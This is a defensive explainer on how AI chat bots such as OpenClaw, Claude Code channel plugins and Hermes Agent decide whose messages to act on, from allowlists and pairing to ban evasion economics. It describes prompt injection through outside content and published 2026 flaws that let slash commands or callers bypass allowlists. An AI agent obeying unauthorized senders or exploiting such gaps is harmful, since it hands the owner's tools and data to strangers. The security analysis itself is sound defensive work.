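# Blocklists and room allowlists for AI chat bots: what they stop and what they miss

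## What are blocklists and room allowlists for chat bots?

A blocklist for a chat bot names users or servers whose messages the bot refuses; it accepts everyone else's. A room allowlist names the only rooms in which the bot accepts messages. Owners often combine them with a sender allowlist, which names the only users whose messages the bot accepts. All of these lists determine whose messages can trigger the bot.

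A chat bot here means an AI agent with an account on a platform such as Discord, Slack, Telegram or Matrix. It reads what people write, passes the text to a language model and posts the model's answer. Many bots have tools, which are programs the model can call. OpenClaw, software that people run on their own machines to connect a model to their messaging accounts, can execute arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if given access to WhatsApp, message anyone. Anyone who can write to the bot can try to misuse those abilities. According to OpenClaw's developers, most failures happen when someone messages the bot and it does what they ask, without any sophisticated attack.

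### The path of a message

Suppose Ana belongs to a software project's Discord server. In the room #help, she types a question and addresses the project's bot by name. Her app sends the text to Discord, which checks which account she is logged in to and whether that account may post in #help. Discord then delivers the message to the people in the room and to the program that runs the bot's account. The message includes identifiers for Ana's account, the room and the server. Ana can change the name shown beside her message, but not her account's identifier.

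The receiving program is ordinary code on the owner's computer or a rented server. OpenClaw calls it the gateway. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, it handles routing, authentication and session management and never interacts with the model directly. The program does the admission check before any model runs, by comparing the identifiers on Ana's message with the owner's lists.

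OpenClaw's *Groups* describes the three results the check usually has in a shared room. If the room is not on the allowlist, the program drops the message. If the room is on the list but Ana forgot to address the bot, the program stores her message without starting a run. If the room is on the list and she addressed the bot, her message triggers it. The rule that a bot in a room responds only when someone addresses it is called mention gating.

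OpenClaw's *Messages* describes what else happens between a message's arrival and the answer. The program assigns each message to a session (the running record of one conversation), discards copies that the platform delivers again after a lost connection, and can merge a quick burst of texts from one sender. If the bot is already busy in that session, the program by default adds the new message to the current run. It then assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads during the run. The program labels Ana's question as the message to answer and places above it what others have written in the room since the bot's last reply. The model reads all this, calls tools if it needs them, and produces an answer, which the program posts in #help.

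Ana's message triggered the run, but the model also read words written by other people. By default, OpenClaw uses the lists to control who can trigger the bot, but it leaves quoted and earlier messages in the context unchanged, whoever wrote them.

Messages take a shorter path to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. A plugin picks up messages from Telegram or Discord and pushes them into a session the user already has open. The plugin keeps a sender allowlist and silently drops messages from everyone else. In both designs, a refused message does not start the model, so clever wording cannot get the sender past the check, and the owner does not pay for a model run.

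### What an owner assumes in choosing a list

An owner who relies on a blocklist assumes that the bad accounts are already known. This can be reasonable in a small community with one persistent nuisance, but not in a public server, where the list contains only people who have caused trouble before.

With a sender allowlist, the owner instead has to know the good accounts and trust them with whatever the bot lets them do, which can be much more than asking questions. Some of Anthropic's plugins can relay permission prompts to the chat, where anyone who can reply can approve or deny the agent's use of tools. The owner also has to keep the list up to date. Both Anthropic and OpenClaw make this easier with pairing, in which an unknown sender receives a one-time code and the owner approves it.

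Putting a room on an allowlist means assuming that everyone in it is acceptable. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity to which a system grants access a "principal" and described it as the unit of accountability. A principal usually stands for one person, and they called one that several people can use a protection group. A room on an allowlist works like a protection group. If the bot's owner grants access to #help, anyone in #help can use the bot. Whoever invites people to the room therefore decides who may use the bot, and that person need not be the bot's owner.

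Real configurations combine these lists and the assumptions behind them. In OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, an owner can restrict a whole server to a few named users and then open one room in it to any sender. An owner can also base a sender allowlist on a room, so that anyone who can currently see #maintainers may send the bot direct messages. That allowlist changes whenever a server administrator changes who can see the room, even though it looks like a list of known people.

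### Fail-safe defaults

A blocklist is default-allow, meaning it admits any sender the owner hasn't blocked, while an allowlist is default-deny and admits only senders the owner has approved. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default-deny in their paper, where "fail-safe defaults" is one of eight design principles and means to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

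Part of the 1975 argument is that the designer of any large system will overlook some cases, and that denying access by default is safer there. For a chat bot, the overlooked case is usually a person, such as someone who joined the server an hour ago.

Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice than mistakes in a blocklist. If an owner mistypes one digit of a colleague's account identifier on an allowlist, the colleague is locked out and complains, probably the same day. The same mistake on a blocklist leaves a troublemaker free to use the bot, and nothing in normal operation draws attention to it. OpenClaw's Discord settings can produce a harmless but irritating version of the allowlist error. If the owner lists no rooms for a server, the bot works in every room it can see. Adding a single room turns the setting into an allowlist, and people who only meant to give that room special treatment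 find that the bot has stopped responding everywhere else.

OpenClaw follows the principle in most places. It restricts shared rooms by default, refuses all group messages when the group allowlist is empty, and treats a sender as unauthorized when Discord fails to answer a membership query. But according to OpenClaw's security guidance, slash commands (typed instructions that begin with "/") are effectively open in any channel whose allowlist is empty. An owner might wrongly assume that an empty list blocks commands too.

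In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, Massacci questions whether refusing access is always safe. He argues that the principle may no longer suffice for computer systems that control physical things, such as cars and planes. The objection matters little for most chat bots, because wrongly refusing a question only delays somebody. It matters more if staff use the bot to shut down failing equipment at night. Even then, giving staff a second way to reach the equipment seems better than opening the bot to strangers.

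### Identification, authentication and authorization

Suppose someone using the name "Marta" posts a message in a room asking the bot to restart a server. Identification means establishing which account is given as the sender. The program should read the identifier that Discord attached to the message. If it reads the display name instead, anyone who copies that name can pass as Marta.

Saltzer and Schroeder define authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. The bot's program does almost none of this and relies on Discord, which verified Marta's identity when she logged in. If somebody else sends a message from her unlocked phone, Discord delivers it with the same identifier.

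Authorization is the step that grants access, and the owner's lists control it. The program looks for Marta's identifier on the allowlist and finds it. A stranger with a genuine account passes identification and authentication as Marta does, because the stranger really holds that account, and fails only at authorization. The grant is coarse, because it lets Marta's message start the bot without settling whether she in particular should be restarting servers. OpenClaw warns that when several people can message one agent with tools, each of them can steer the same set of permissions.

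### Three things that users call blocking

People say that a bot has "blocked" someone when any of three things has happened. The table gives the position on Discord.

| Action | Who can do it | What the person can still see | What the person can still write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot ignores the account | The bot's owner | The whole room, including the bot's answers to others | Anything the room permits, though it will not trigger the bot |
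| The server bans the account | The server's moderators | Nothing in that server; other servers as before | Nothing in that server; other servers as before |
| The platform suspends the account | Discord | Nothing through that account | Nothing through that account |

When a bot ignores an account, only the bot's own program refuses the messages, and Discord isn't involved. The ignored person may not notice, since the usual sign is silence. Their messages stay in the room, where other people read them and the program may collect them as context for a run that somebody else triggers. This is most like one user personally blocking another. Guiding Tech's *What Happens When You Block Someone on Discord* explains that the app hides the blocked person's messages from the user who blocked them, while the blocked person can still read everything that user writes in a shared server. However, a personal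 block stops direct messages, while a bot that ignores an account still receives them and discards them.

Only the people who run a server can ban someone from it. Discord's *Keeping Your Server & Community Safe* distinguishes a ban, which removes a member and prevents any return, from a kick, after which the person can rejoin, and a time-out, which temporarily stops them from posting, reacting or joining calls. A bot's owner who is only a guest in the server can ask the moderators for any of these but cannot impose them. A ban applies only to that server, so the person can still write to the bot in another server they share. To make the bot ignore someone everywhere, its owner needs the account's identifier and should copy it early, because Discord cautions that nobody can retrieve it from the person's messages if a ban deletes them.

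A ban can also block people it was not meant for. In *University Students Unable to Join Server Due to Same IP Address*, a post on Discord's support site, the owner of a student server reports that after one ban, others on the same dormitory floor could no longer join. The owner attributed this to a shared internet address. Both the report and the explanation come from one person. A bot that compares only account identifiers would not have this side effect.

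Discord suspends accounts to enforce its terms of service and community guidelines. According to Guiding Tech's *How to Ban or Unban Someone on Discord*, a suspended user is barred from using any server and from creating new accounts. The bot's owner can report an account, but Discord decides whether to suspend it.

### What the owner has to lose

The bot's tools need the most protection, because a stranger who controls them can act with the owner's permissions. Private data needs almost as much. The bot may be able to open the owner's files and saved passwords, and OpenClaw keeps transcripts of past conversations on disk. By default, OpenClaw also puts everyone's direct messages into one session, so an answer to one permitted sender can draw on what another wrote in confidence.

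Cost and availability are easier to overlook. Every run uses a model, and on a paid service the owner is charged whether or not the request was sensible. Too many messages can also keep the bot from people who need it. OpenClaw's queue holds 20 waiting messages by default and condenses the overflow into a summary, so a real request may be reduced to one line among other people's unwanted messages.

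Each list protects these things only as far as its assumption holds. A blocked person can open a new account that isn't on the blocklist. An outsider can try to pass as someone on the sender allowlist by copying a name or taking over an account. In an allowlisted room, a member the owner has never met can start the bot as easily as a close colleague can, unless the owner also restricts senders there. Even a bot that only its owner can message may read outsiders' words in web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs. OpenClaw cautions that any of these can carry a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

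## How does a bot decide whether to act on a message?

The program that runs the bot's account first checks where a message came from, because OpenClaw has separate rules for direct messages and for rooms. Permission to use the bot in one does not grant permission to use it in the other.

### Direct messages

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages, and the owner chooses one. Under `disabled`, the bot ignores every direct message. Under `allowlist`, it accepts messages from listed senders and drops the rest. Under `pairing`, the default, it accepts messages only from approved senders, but an unknown sender receives a code that the owner can approve. Under `open`, it accepts messages from anyone.

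To open the bot to everyone, the owner must both set the policy to `open` and add an asterisk, which stands for every sender, to the list of permitted senders. If the policy is `open` but the list contains only particular people, OpenClaw still admits only those people, so one careless edit doesn't make a private bot public.

Instead of repeating the same people in several lists of allowed senders, the owner can define a named group and refer to it in each list. According to OpenClaw's *Access groups*, a group gives its members no access until a list refers to it. If Marta uses both Telegram and Discord, the group needs her ID on each platform, because the program doesn't match accounts across them.

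When one installation runs several Discord bots, a bot account with no list of its own uses the general Discord list. It never uses the list belonging to the account named `default`, despite that account's name.

### Pairing, from first message to approved ID

Under the pairing policy, when someone writes to the bot for the first time, OpenClaw holds the message back from the model, records a request and replies with a code. The code is eight characters long and uses capital letters and digits, except those people confuse, such as 0 and O. It expires after an hour, and the sender doesn't get another by writing again before then. OpenClaw keeps at most three requests waiting on each platform and ignores further ones until a request expires or the owner approves one.

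The owner can see the waiting requests at the command line or in OpenClaw's control panel, and approves the one with Tomas's code. The program then saves his account ID to a file of approved senders, which it combines with the list in the owner's configuration. From then on it recognizes Tomas by that ID, and he no longer needs the code.

The code is useful only if the owner checks whose it is. The list of requests shows every waiting code, so the owner can approve one without speaking to the person who received it. If Tomas reads his code out over the phone, the owner learns that the account belongs to him. Without that check, the owner knows only that somebody wrote to the bot. The limit of three requests keeps the queue short, but it also lets three curious strangers keep Tomas from getting a code for up to an hour.

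According to OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI*, if the bot has no command owner yet, approving a sender's code at the command line also makes that sender the command owner. The command owner may change the configuration from the chat and approve dangerous actions. Someone who sets up a bot and tests pairing with a friend's account before their own therefore makes the friend command owner. In the control panel, a separate checkbox grants this role. Later approvals only allow direct messages, so if Tomas mentions the bot in a server room, the program checks the room's lists and ignores his pairing.

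### Servers, rooms and senders

The owner chooses one of three general policies for rooms. With `disabled`, OpenClaw drops every room message. With `open`, it skips the lists and applies only the mention rule. With `allowlist`, the default, the server must be on the owner's list. If the owner has also listed rooms within that server, the message must come from one of them. A thread follows the settings of the room it belongs to.

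The owner can then restrict senders by user or by role. A role is a label that a server's administrators give to members, such as "moderator". Listing a role saves work when moderators come and go, but it lets whoever assigns that role admit people to the bot. A sender needs to match only one of the two lists, and the owner can't require both. Listing three colleagues and the moderator role therefore admits those colleagues and every moderator. If the owner lists neither users nor roles, every member who can write in an accepted room passes. OpenClaw recommends using IDs for these entries because names are less safe.

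OpenClaw applies the mention rule after the lists. A message satisfies the rule if it mentions the bot with Discord's @ sign or replies to one of the bot's messages. Owners can also define plain-text words that trigger the bot. If they define none, OpenClaw derives them from the agent's name, so a passing remark about the bot may trigger it. An optional setting makes the program drop messages addressed to someone else.

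Mention gating keeps the bot quiet in a busy room and saves money, but it doesn't keep anyone out, since anyone who can write in the room can type a mention. A stranger's reply to the bot satisfies the mention rule, but the program still rejects the message if the sender list excludes them.

### When the program cannot find out

Some list entries require information that the message doesn't contain. A direct message on Discord doesn't include the sender's server membership, so the program has to query Discord before it can apply a list based on who can see #maintainers. It refuses the message if the query fails or if the room belongs to a different server. A fault at Discord can therefore lock out a real maintainer while it lasts.

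The program also restricts access when the configuration is wrong or incomplete. If a list refers to a group that doesn't exist, perhaps because the owner misspelled its name, that entry admits nobody. If all the settings for a platform are missing, the program uses the `allowlist` policy for rooms there, even when the owner's general default is `open`.

Owners can change the lists without restarting the bot, and the new rules apply to new messages. According to OpenClaw, work the program has already accepted keeps the context it started with. Removing someone from an allowlist stops their next message, but it probably won't stop a task the bot has already begun for them.

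### A worked configuration

One of OpenClaw's example configurations combines most of these rules. Its server-wide settings require a mention and list the owner as the only user. An entry for one always-on room, called #ask-the-bot here, drops the mention requirement and accepts every sender. A wildcard entry covers all other rooms and requires a mention.

The asterisk has two meanings in the configuration. In a list of users it means any sender, and as the name of a room entry it means any room without its own entry. The example doesn't change the policy for direct messages, so they use the default, pairing.

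| Sender | Place | Mentions the bot? | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | #ask-the-bot | No | The bot runs | The room's entry accepts every sender and requires no mention |
| Stranger | #general | Yes | The program refuses | The wildcard entry has no user list, so the server's list applies |
| Owner | #general | Yes | The bot runs | The owner is on the server's list and has mentioned the bot |
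| Owner | #general | No | The bot does not run | The program keeps the message only as possible context |
| Stranger | Direct message | No | The program sends a pairing code | The pairing policy applies |
| Owner | Direct message | No | The bot runs only if the owner has paired or is on the direct-message list | The server's user list does not cover direct messages |

The program can still answer a direct message from the owner with a pairing code, because the configuration includes the owner's ID only in the server's user list.

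Opening #ask-the-bot also has drawbacks. By default, every message in an always-on room counts as a request, so two members talking to each other there can keep triggering the model. The owner can change this so that the model receives such messages as background context rather than as requests. An asterisk in an allowlist also effectively opens slash commands to everyone, along with ordinary conversation. An owner who wants strangers to ask questions but not issue commands should write a separate list of people who may use commands.

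#### Why one room entry silences the others

If the owner deleted the wildcard entry, the bot would stop answering in #general, even to the owner. This is because the program uses the same setting to hold special instructions for particular rooms and to list the permitted rooms.

Once the setting contains any entries, the program refuses every message that doesn't match one. The wildcard entry matches the other rooms.

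#### Why a room can admit people the server's list leaves out

The bot accepted the stranger's message in #ask-the-bot, even though the server's user list contains only the owner, because a value in a room entry replaces the server's value for the same setting. If a room entry omits a setting, as the wildcard entry omits the user list, the server's value applies.

The server's user list is therefore a default that any room can override, so an owner can't tell who can use the bot from that list alone. This design lets the owner open #ask-the-bot without opening other rooms. If the server's list set an upper limit, the owner would have to open the whole server and then close every other room separately, and any room they forgot would be open to strangers. OpenClaw is stricter about tools. If the owner denies a tool globally, a room's settings cannot restore it.

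### How Claude Code and Hermes Agent differ

Anthropic's plugins for Claude Code make a simpler check. Anthropic's *Channels reference* tells developers to check the sender's ID, rather than the room's, against the allowlist before the plugin passes anything to the session. A plugin that made only this check, with only the owner on its list, would accept all three of the owner's messages in the table and none of the stranger's. The owner could not open a room to everyone, but would have much less to misconfigure.

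The Telegram and Discord plugins build their lists by pairing, in which the user approves a code inside the Claude Code session. For Telegram, Anthropic then has the user take another step so that only their own account has access. The iMessage plugin doesn't need pairing for the user because it reads the user's own addresses from the computer's message database when it starts.

Claude Code also restricts which plugins may deliver messages. The user has to name the plugin when starting the session. While the feature remains a research preview, the plugin must normally also be on a list kept by Anthropic or the user's organization. If the user forgets to name the plugin, none of its messages get through, even from people on its sender list.

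Hermes Agent, an AI agent from the company Nous Research, works more like OpenClaw. According to its *Discord Setup*, it checks authorization before the mention rule. If the owner configures no users, roles or rooms, it refuses everyone. Before version 0.18 it was open by default, but owners now have to opt in to that behavior.

If the owner of a Hermes bot lists rooms but no users, members can use the bot in those rooms. Once the bot has taken part in a thread, it answers later messages there without requiring a mention, unless the owner changes the setting. By default, anyone allowed to use the bot can also run every slash command. To prevent this, the owner has to name administrators separately for direct messages and server rooms.

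Hermes reads its settings from environment variables and a configuration file. If a setting appears in both, the environment variable overrides the file. An owner who adds a room to the file and sees no change may have an older list in an environment variable.

### Which products have a true blocklist?

Of these three products, only Hermes Agent has a documented blocklist on Discord, and it blocks rooms rather than people. The bot never responds in an ignored room or its threads, even when someone mentions it. Nous Research gives this list priority over every other room setting, so a room on both the blocklist and the allowlist stays blocked.

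The documented Discord rules of OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes Agent include no setting that blocks one person's account while accepting everyone else's. The owner can dismiss a pairing request in OpenClaw's control panel, but the sender can make another. Some smaller open-source Discord bots have blocklists as well as allowlists for users, roles and rooms. In such a bot, an empty user allowlist can mean that everyone may use it, the opposite of what an empty group allowlist means in OpenClaw.

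A user blocklist would add nothing where the owner lists every acceptable person by ID, because the owner can leave out anyone unwanted. It would help in an open room or where the owner admits people by role. Suppose an OpenClaw owner accepts all moderators and then wants to refuse one of them. The role is enough to admit that person, so the owner must either get the server's administrators to remove it from them or replace the role entry with a list of the other moderators.

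### Complete mediation

Even a well-chosen list can't stop a request that the bot never checks against it. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle of "complete mediation" requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. For a chat bot, this means checking every way a person can make it act.

On Discord, a person can also use a bot without typing a message, by choosing a slash command from a menu, pressing a button under the bot's answer or adding a reaction. Discord delivers commands and button presses as "interactions", separately from messages, so a developer may handle them in a different part of the program. If the developer puts the room check only in the part that handles messages, it won't cover commands or button presses. Typing messages in the wrong room won't reveal this gap, so testers need to try a slash command there too.

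People may see OpenClaw's slash commands in Discord's menu even if they don't have permission to use them. OpenClaw checks permission when someone tries a command. If they don't have it, OpenClaw replies that they are not authorized.

#### One check for many kinds of event

OpenClaw's *Channel ingress API* describes shared code for these decisions and calls it experimental. The plugin for a platform supplies the sender's ID, the conversation, the kind of event and the owner's lists. The shared code works out which lists apply, then returns separate results for the sender, the room, any command and the mention rule.

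Plugin developers are not supposed to combine the lists themselves before passing them to the shared code. That seems wise, because each plugin that did so would contain another copy of the rules that someone could forget to update. The protection still depends on every plugin calling the shared code, and OpenClaw keeps an older interface available for plugins from other developers.

Different events need somewhat different checks. The code can accept a button press only from the person whose message the button belongs to. Button presses, reactions and native slash commands shouldn't start pairing, because a stranger could then get a pairing code by clicking on something. The shared code also lets a plugin's internal events skip the checks, which is reasonable as long as outsiders can't trigger an event that the plugin wrongly treats as internal.

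#### Messages that arrive late or from other bots

Owners of Nous Research's Hermes Agent can set the bot to look for messages it missed while disconnected from Discord. A developer could easily overlook this entry path, but Hermes Agent puts the recovered messages through the same authorization, mention and room checks as live ones. If the recovery code skipped these checks, a stranger's message could reach the model merely because it arrived during an outage.

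Hermes ignores other bots by default. If the owner accepts their messages, a bot must normally mention Hermes to start a conversation, but for about two seconds afterward its further messages in the same room need no mention. Each accepted message renews that period, so Hermes can receive all of a long answer that the sending bot splits into several messages. Nous Research acknowledges that unrelated messages, including attachments and commands, can also get through, although the room restrictions still apply.

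### Flaws in OpenClaw's checks

Advisories published in 2026 show how OpenClaw's checks failed in practice. They rate severity from 0 to 10 on a common scale.

#### Slash commands that skipped the room list

GHSA-rvvf-6vh3-9j43 concerns group DMs, which are private Discord conversations among several people outside any server. OpenClaw ignores these by default, but an owner can turn them on and list the ones where the bot may answer. Slash commands bypassed that list, so a bot limited to one group DM could have accepted commands from another.

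GitLab's *Discord Slash Commands Bypass Group DM Channel Allowlist* (2026) rates the flaw 5.4, or medium. An attacker with low privileges could exploit it over the network without any action by the owner. The rating assumes a limited effect on data confidentiality and integrity. The flaw affected all versions before 2026.3.31, and upgrading to that version or later fixes it. Changing the allowlist would not have helped, because the bot did not apply it to slash commands.

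Vulners' *Slack interactive callbacks could skip configured sender checks in some shared-workspace flows* describes a similar problem in Slack, where OpenClaw could sometimes accept a button press or a submitted form before it had fully checked the sender. This affected shared workspaces whose owners relied on sender restrictions.

#### Callers who could rewrite the allowlist

The allowlist needs protection because whoever can edit it can admit anyone. Other programs can connect to OpenClaw's gateway, and each connection has its own permissions. The `operator.write` permission lets a program send chat messages through the gateway, but changing the configuration requires `operator.admin`.

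GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 describes a way around that division. The gateway refused direct configuration changes from a program with only write permission. But OpenClaw also has a chat command, `/allowlist`, which adds and removes permitted senders. The gateway marked chat messages from such a program as coming from someone authorized to use commands, and `/allowlist` relied on that mark and saved the new list without checking for admin permission.

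The attacker needed an authenticated connection with write permission, which an ordinary stranger on Discord would not have. The flaw also depended on a common setup where the owner has not written a stricter list of who may use commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates it 7.1, or high. That score uses a newer version of the scale than GitLab's 5.4, so the two are not strictly comparable.

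OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.24. The remedy in OSV's *Gateway operator.write Can Reach Admin-Class Channel Allowlist Persistence via chat.send* is to check for admin permission before the program edits or saves the list. The developers had already added that check to the commands for changing the configuration and plugins, but not to `/allowlist`. The omission is a good reason to put a check next to the action it protects, so that every route to the action has to pass it.

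The same command had another gap (GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v), which let someone the owner had authorized to use the bot attempt to change the allowlist for a different channel (OpenClaw's usual word for a connected platform). GitLab's */allowlist omits owner-only enforcement for cross-channel allowlist writes* (2026) rates its severity 3.3 (low) and lists local access and low privileges as preconditions. Version 2026.4.8 fixed the gap.

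The low score is based on a small effect on availability and none on data integrity, which seems lenient for a flaw in the control over who may edit an allowlist. The score may reflect the advisory's premise that OpenClaw is one user's local assistant, rather than a service shared by people who don't trust each other. An owner who lets many people use the bot has reason to take the flaw more seriously than the score suggests.

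#### Checks that compared the wrong thing

A check can also run every time but match the wrong identifier. OpenClaw lets owners list the people who may use commands, but OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) reports that the program could compare this list with the conversation's identifier as well as the sender's. If an owner had listed a room's identifier, people in that room could gain permission to use commands. OSV rates the flaw 7.1 (high).

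A similar confusion involved the asterisk, which an owner can use to accept messages from anyone. According to Vulners' *Owner-enforced commands could accept wildcard channel senders as command owners*, versions of the program before 2026.4.21 could, with certain plugins, treat that setting as permission for anyone to run commands reserved for the owner.

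## What does blocking a user achieve when new accounts are cheap?

Suppose a member called Rex keeps asking the bot in #help for its owner's saved passwords, and the owner blocks him. The program stores the ID of Rex's account and drops every later message that carries it. If Rex registers again, Discord gives the new account a different ID, which isn't on the blocklist. The program can't link the two accounts, because Discord doesn't pass on Rex's phone number, his internet address or anything else that would connect them. The block therefore applies only to the old account, and it stops Rex himself only if he thinks what he could get out of the bot isn't worth the money or trouble of opening another.

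### One person, many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is named for an attack in which one participant in a system forges several identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central operator. Such a network guards against a faulty computer by giving the same job to several others, but this protection fails if the others all belong to one person.

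In Douceur's model, a computer gets information about the others only through their messages. To check whether two identities belong to different participants, it can set a task that one participant couldn't do alone, or it can rely on reports from identities it already accepts.

Requiring each identity to complete a computing task works badly because participants' computers differ in power. If the task is easy enough for the weakest honest computer, an attacker with ρ times that computer's resources can hold ρ identities. Unless everyone does the task at the same moment, the attacker can create any number of identities by repeating the task with the same resources.

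Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can vouch for any number of new ones. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can gain extra identities when members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members and five needed to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can approach 20 separate groups of five in turn, using a new name each time, and end up with 20 identities.

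Douceur concluded that, without a trusted authority, a network could prevent one participant from posing as many only if participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer needed more participants to vouch for it than there were bad participants. He thought these conditions were unrealistic for any large system.

As a central authority, Discord could in principle limit each person to one account, but in practice its sign-up checks mainly require a small effort. A person who solves a sign-up puzzle on Monday can solve another on Tuesday, which is Douceur's timing problem. Phone numbers are harder to reuse. According to its *Verification Required FAQ*, Discord may ask a user to verify a number that doesn't already belong to another Discord account. This check depends on mobile operators keeping numbers scarce. Douceur warned that apparently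 unrelated changes elsewhere can remove the protection of a system with this kind of hidden dependence, and a cheap supply of virtual numbers is one such change.

### Why newcomers pay

Accounts that are easy to create also harm people who never misuse them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a game theory model to explain why.

In each round, the players pair off at random and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the past moves made under any identifier, but any player can take a new identifier for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

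If players couldn't switch identifiers, a mild rule would keep almost everyone honest: cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails when players can switch freely, because a player can cheat, change names and get the cooperation given to newcomers. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever after a single defection. That would deter cheating in theory, but one malicious player or one accidental defection would end all cooperation.

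Friedman and Resnick call the surviving rule "paying your dues." Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them in some share q of the rounds. q must be large enough to discourage players from starting over, and a short calculation gives its minimum when the population is large and mistakes are rare.

By cheating an established partner, a player gains 1 point. To escape punishment he must return as a newcomer, and he stays in the game long enough to do so with probability 1 − α. In a round with dues, a newcomer who meets an established player gets −1, where an established player would have got 1. A newcomer who meets another newcomer gets 1, where an established player would have got 2. On average the newcomer is therefore worse off by 2(1 − α) + α, which is 2 − α. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

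(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If one player in ten leaves after each round (α = 0.1), q must be at least 0.58, so established players mistreat newcomers in more than half of all rounds. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium gives a noticeably higher average payoff.

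The newcomers have done nothing wrong, but they are penalized too because nobody can distinguish them from people who have just dropped a name with a bad reputation. A bot's owner who gives new accounts fewer requests, or no tools, imposes a similar penalty. The comparison is loose, since an owner can enforce rules directly and gains nothing when a newcomer is worse off, but the owner has the same difficulty telling the two groups apart.

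An entry fee could replace the dues. It would waste less, because the money only changes hands. But the same sum matters more to some people than to others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor players do, so a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out.

### The price of another attempt

A blocklist deters someone like Rex by raising the cost of each attempt. If a new account costs c and he can make k attempts with it before the owner blocks it, blocking adds c/k to the cost of each attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and success is worth V to him, he has reason to continue while pV is greater than c/k plus the attempt's other costs. Each block also takes some of the owner's time. If that time is worth b, it comes to b/k per attempt.

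Researchers at the University of Cambridge publish figures that help to estimate c. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they activate an account, so vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of a number for that one text. The researchers' Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks this market.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic and chose five whose prices and stock a program can collect. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that four vendors are used at any one time. The averages weight each price by the number of verifications on offer, so a low price with little stock has little effect.

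In the index, a Telegram verification cost an average of $0.89 over the year to July 2025. Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025) reported that a Discord verification with a Malaysian number cost one US cent on December 23, 2025.

A finished account costs more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of shops that claim to sell accounts, found one asking $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. These bots seldom work on X, but the difference suggests how much age adds to an account's price.

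| What the sender buys | c | c/k if k = 1 | c/k if k = 5 | c/k if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord verification, Malaysian number | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.002 | $0.0005 |
| Telegram verification, average price | $0.89 | $0.89 | $0.18 | $0.04 |
| New X account, ready-made | $9 | $9 | $1.80 | $0.45 |
| Old X account, ready-made | $20 | $20 | $4 | $1 |

If the owner's passwords are worth $50 to Rex and each attempt to get them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, an attempt is worth five cents to him. A Telegram account costs 89 cents, so he needs at least 18 attempts per account to profit and loses money if the owner blocks him after five. With one-cent Discord verifications, he profits even if only one account in four gets a single message through.

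If noticing and blocking an account takes the owner two minutes, and the owner values their time at $30 an hour, each block costs a dollar, which is a hundred times what Rex paid for the verification. Automatic blocking narrows the gap, but somebody still has to correct the mistakes.

The one-cent figure is probably too low for c, because it covers only the verification. The buyer may also need an email address, and must register the account by hand or with a program. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to whether the numbers were virtual or came from physical SIM cards, since platforms have learned to recognize virtual numbers. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts, a one-cent verification would cost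 about five cents at the lower success rate.

One shop in DomainTools' survey sells ready-made accounts on eleven platforms, including Discord, for $2.10 to $40 each. Even at $2.10, with five attempts per account, c/k is 42 cents, and Rex should give up. So whether blocking deters him on Discord depends a good deal on whether he can register accounts himself. But the model also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. After a block, Rex still has what he learned from his failures, and if he improves with practice, p rises over time.

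### What ban evaders do

Wikipedia has kept unusually good records of people who return after a ban. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) started from 19,395 groups of banned accounts, each of which Wikipedia had traced to a single user. They defined ban evasion as creating a new account after an earlier one is banned, as distinct from sockpuppetry, which is running several accounts at once. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction. Niverthi and colleagues found 32,661 pairs of accounts that fit their definition of ban evasion. They kept only the first pair from each group, to avoid counting the most persistent people many times, which left 8,551.

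The median gap between the ban and the new account was four days and 20 hours, though this varied very widely. The new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the original ones, and made six edits instead of 15. If each edit counts as an attempt, k fell from 15 to 6, so the returning user needed two and a half times as many accounts per attempt. Blocking the same person again therefore had some benefit.

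These figures cover only people whom Wikipedia caught at least twice. They leave out anyone who came back and either behaved well or escaped notice, and the second group may be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's figure that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders. The Wikipedia data also don't show what share of banned users return. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that bans drive a large fraction of people off a platform, while a few carry on.

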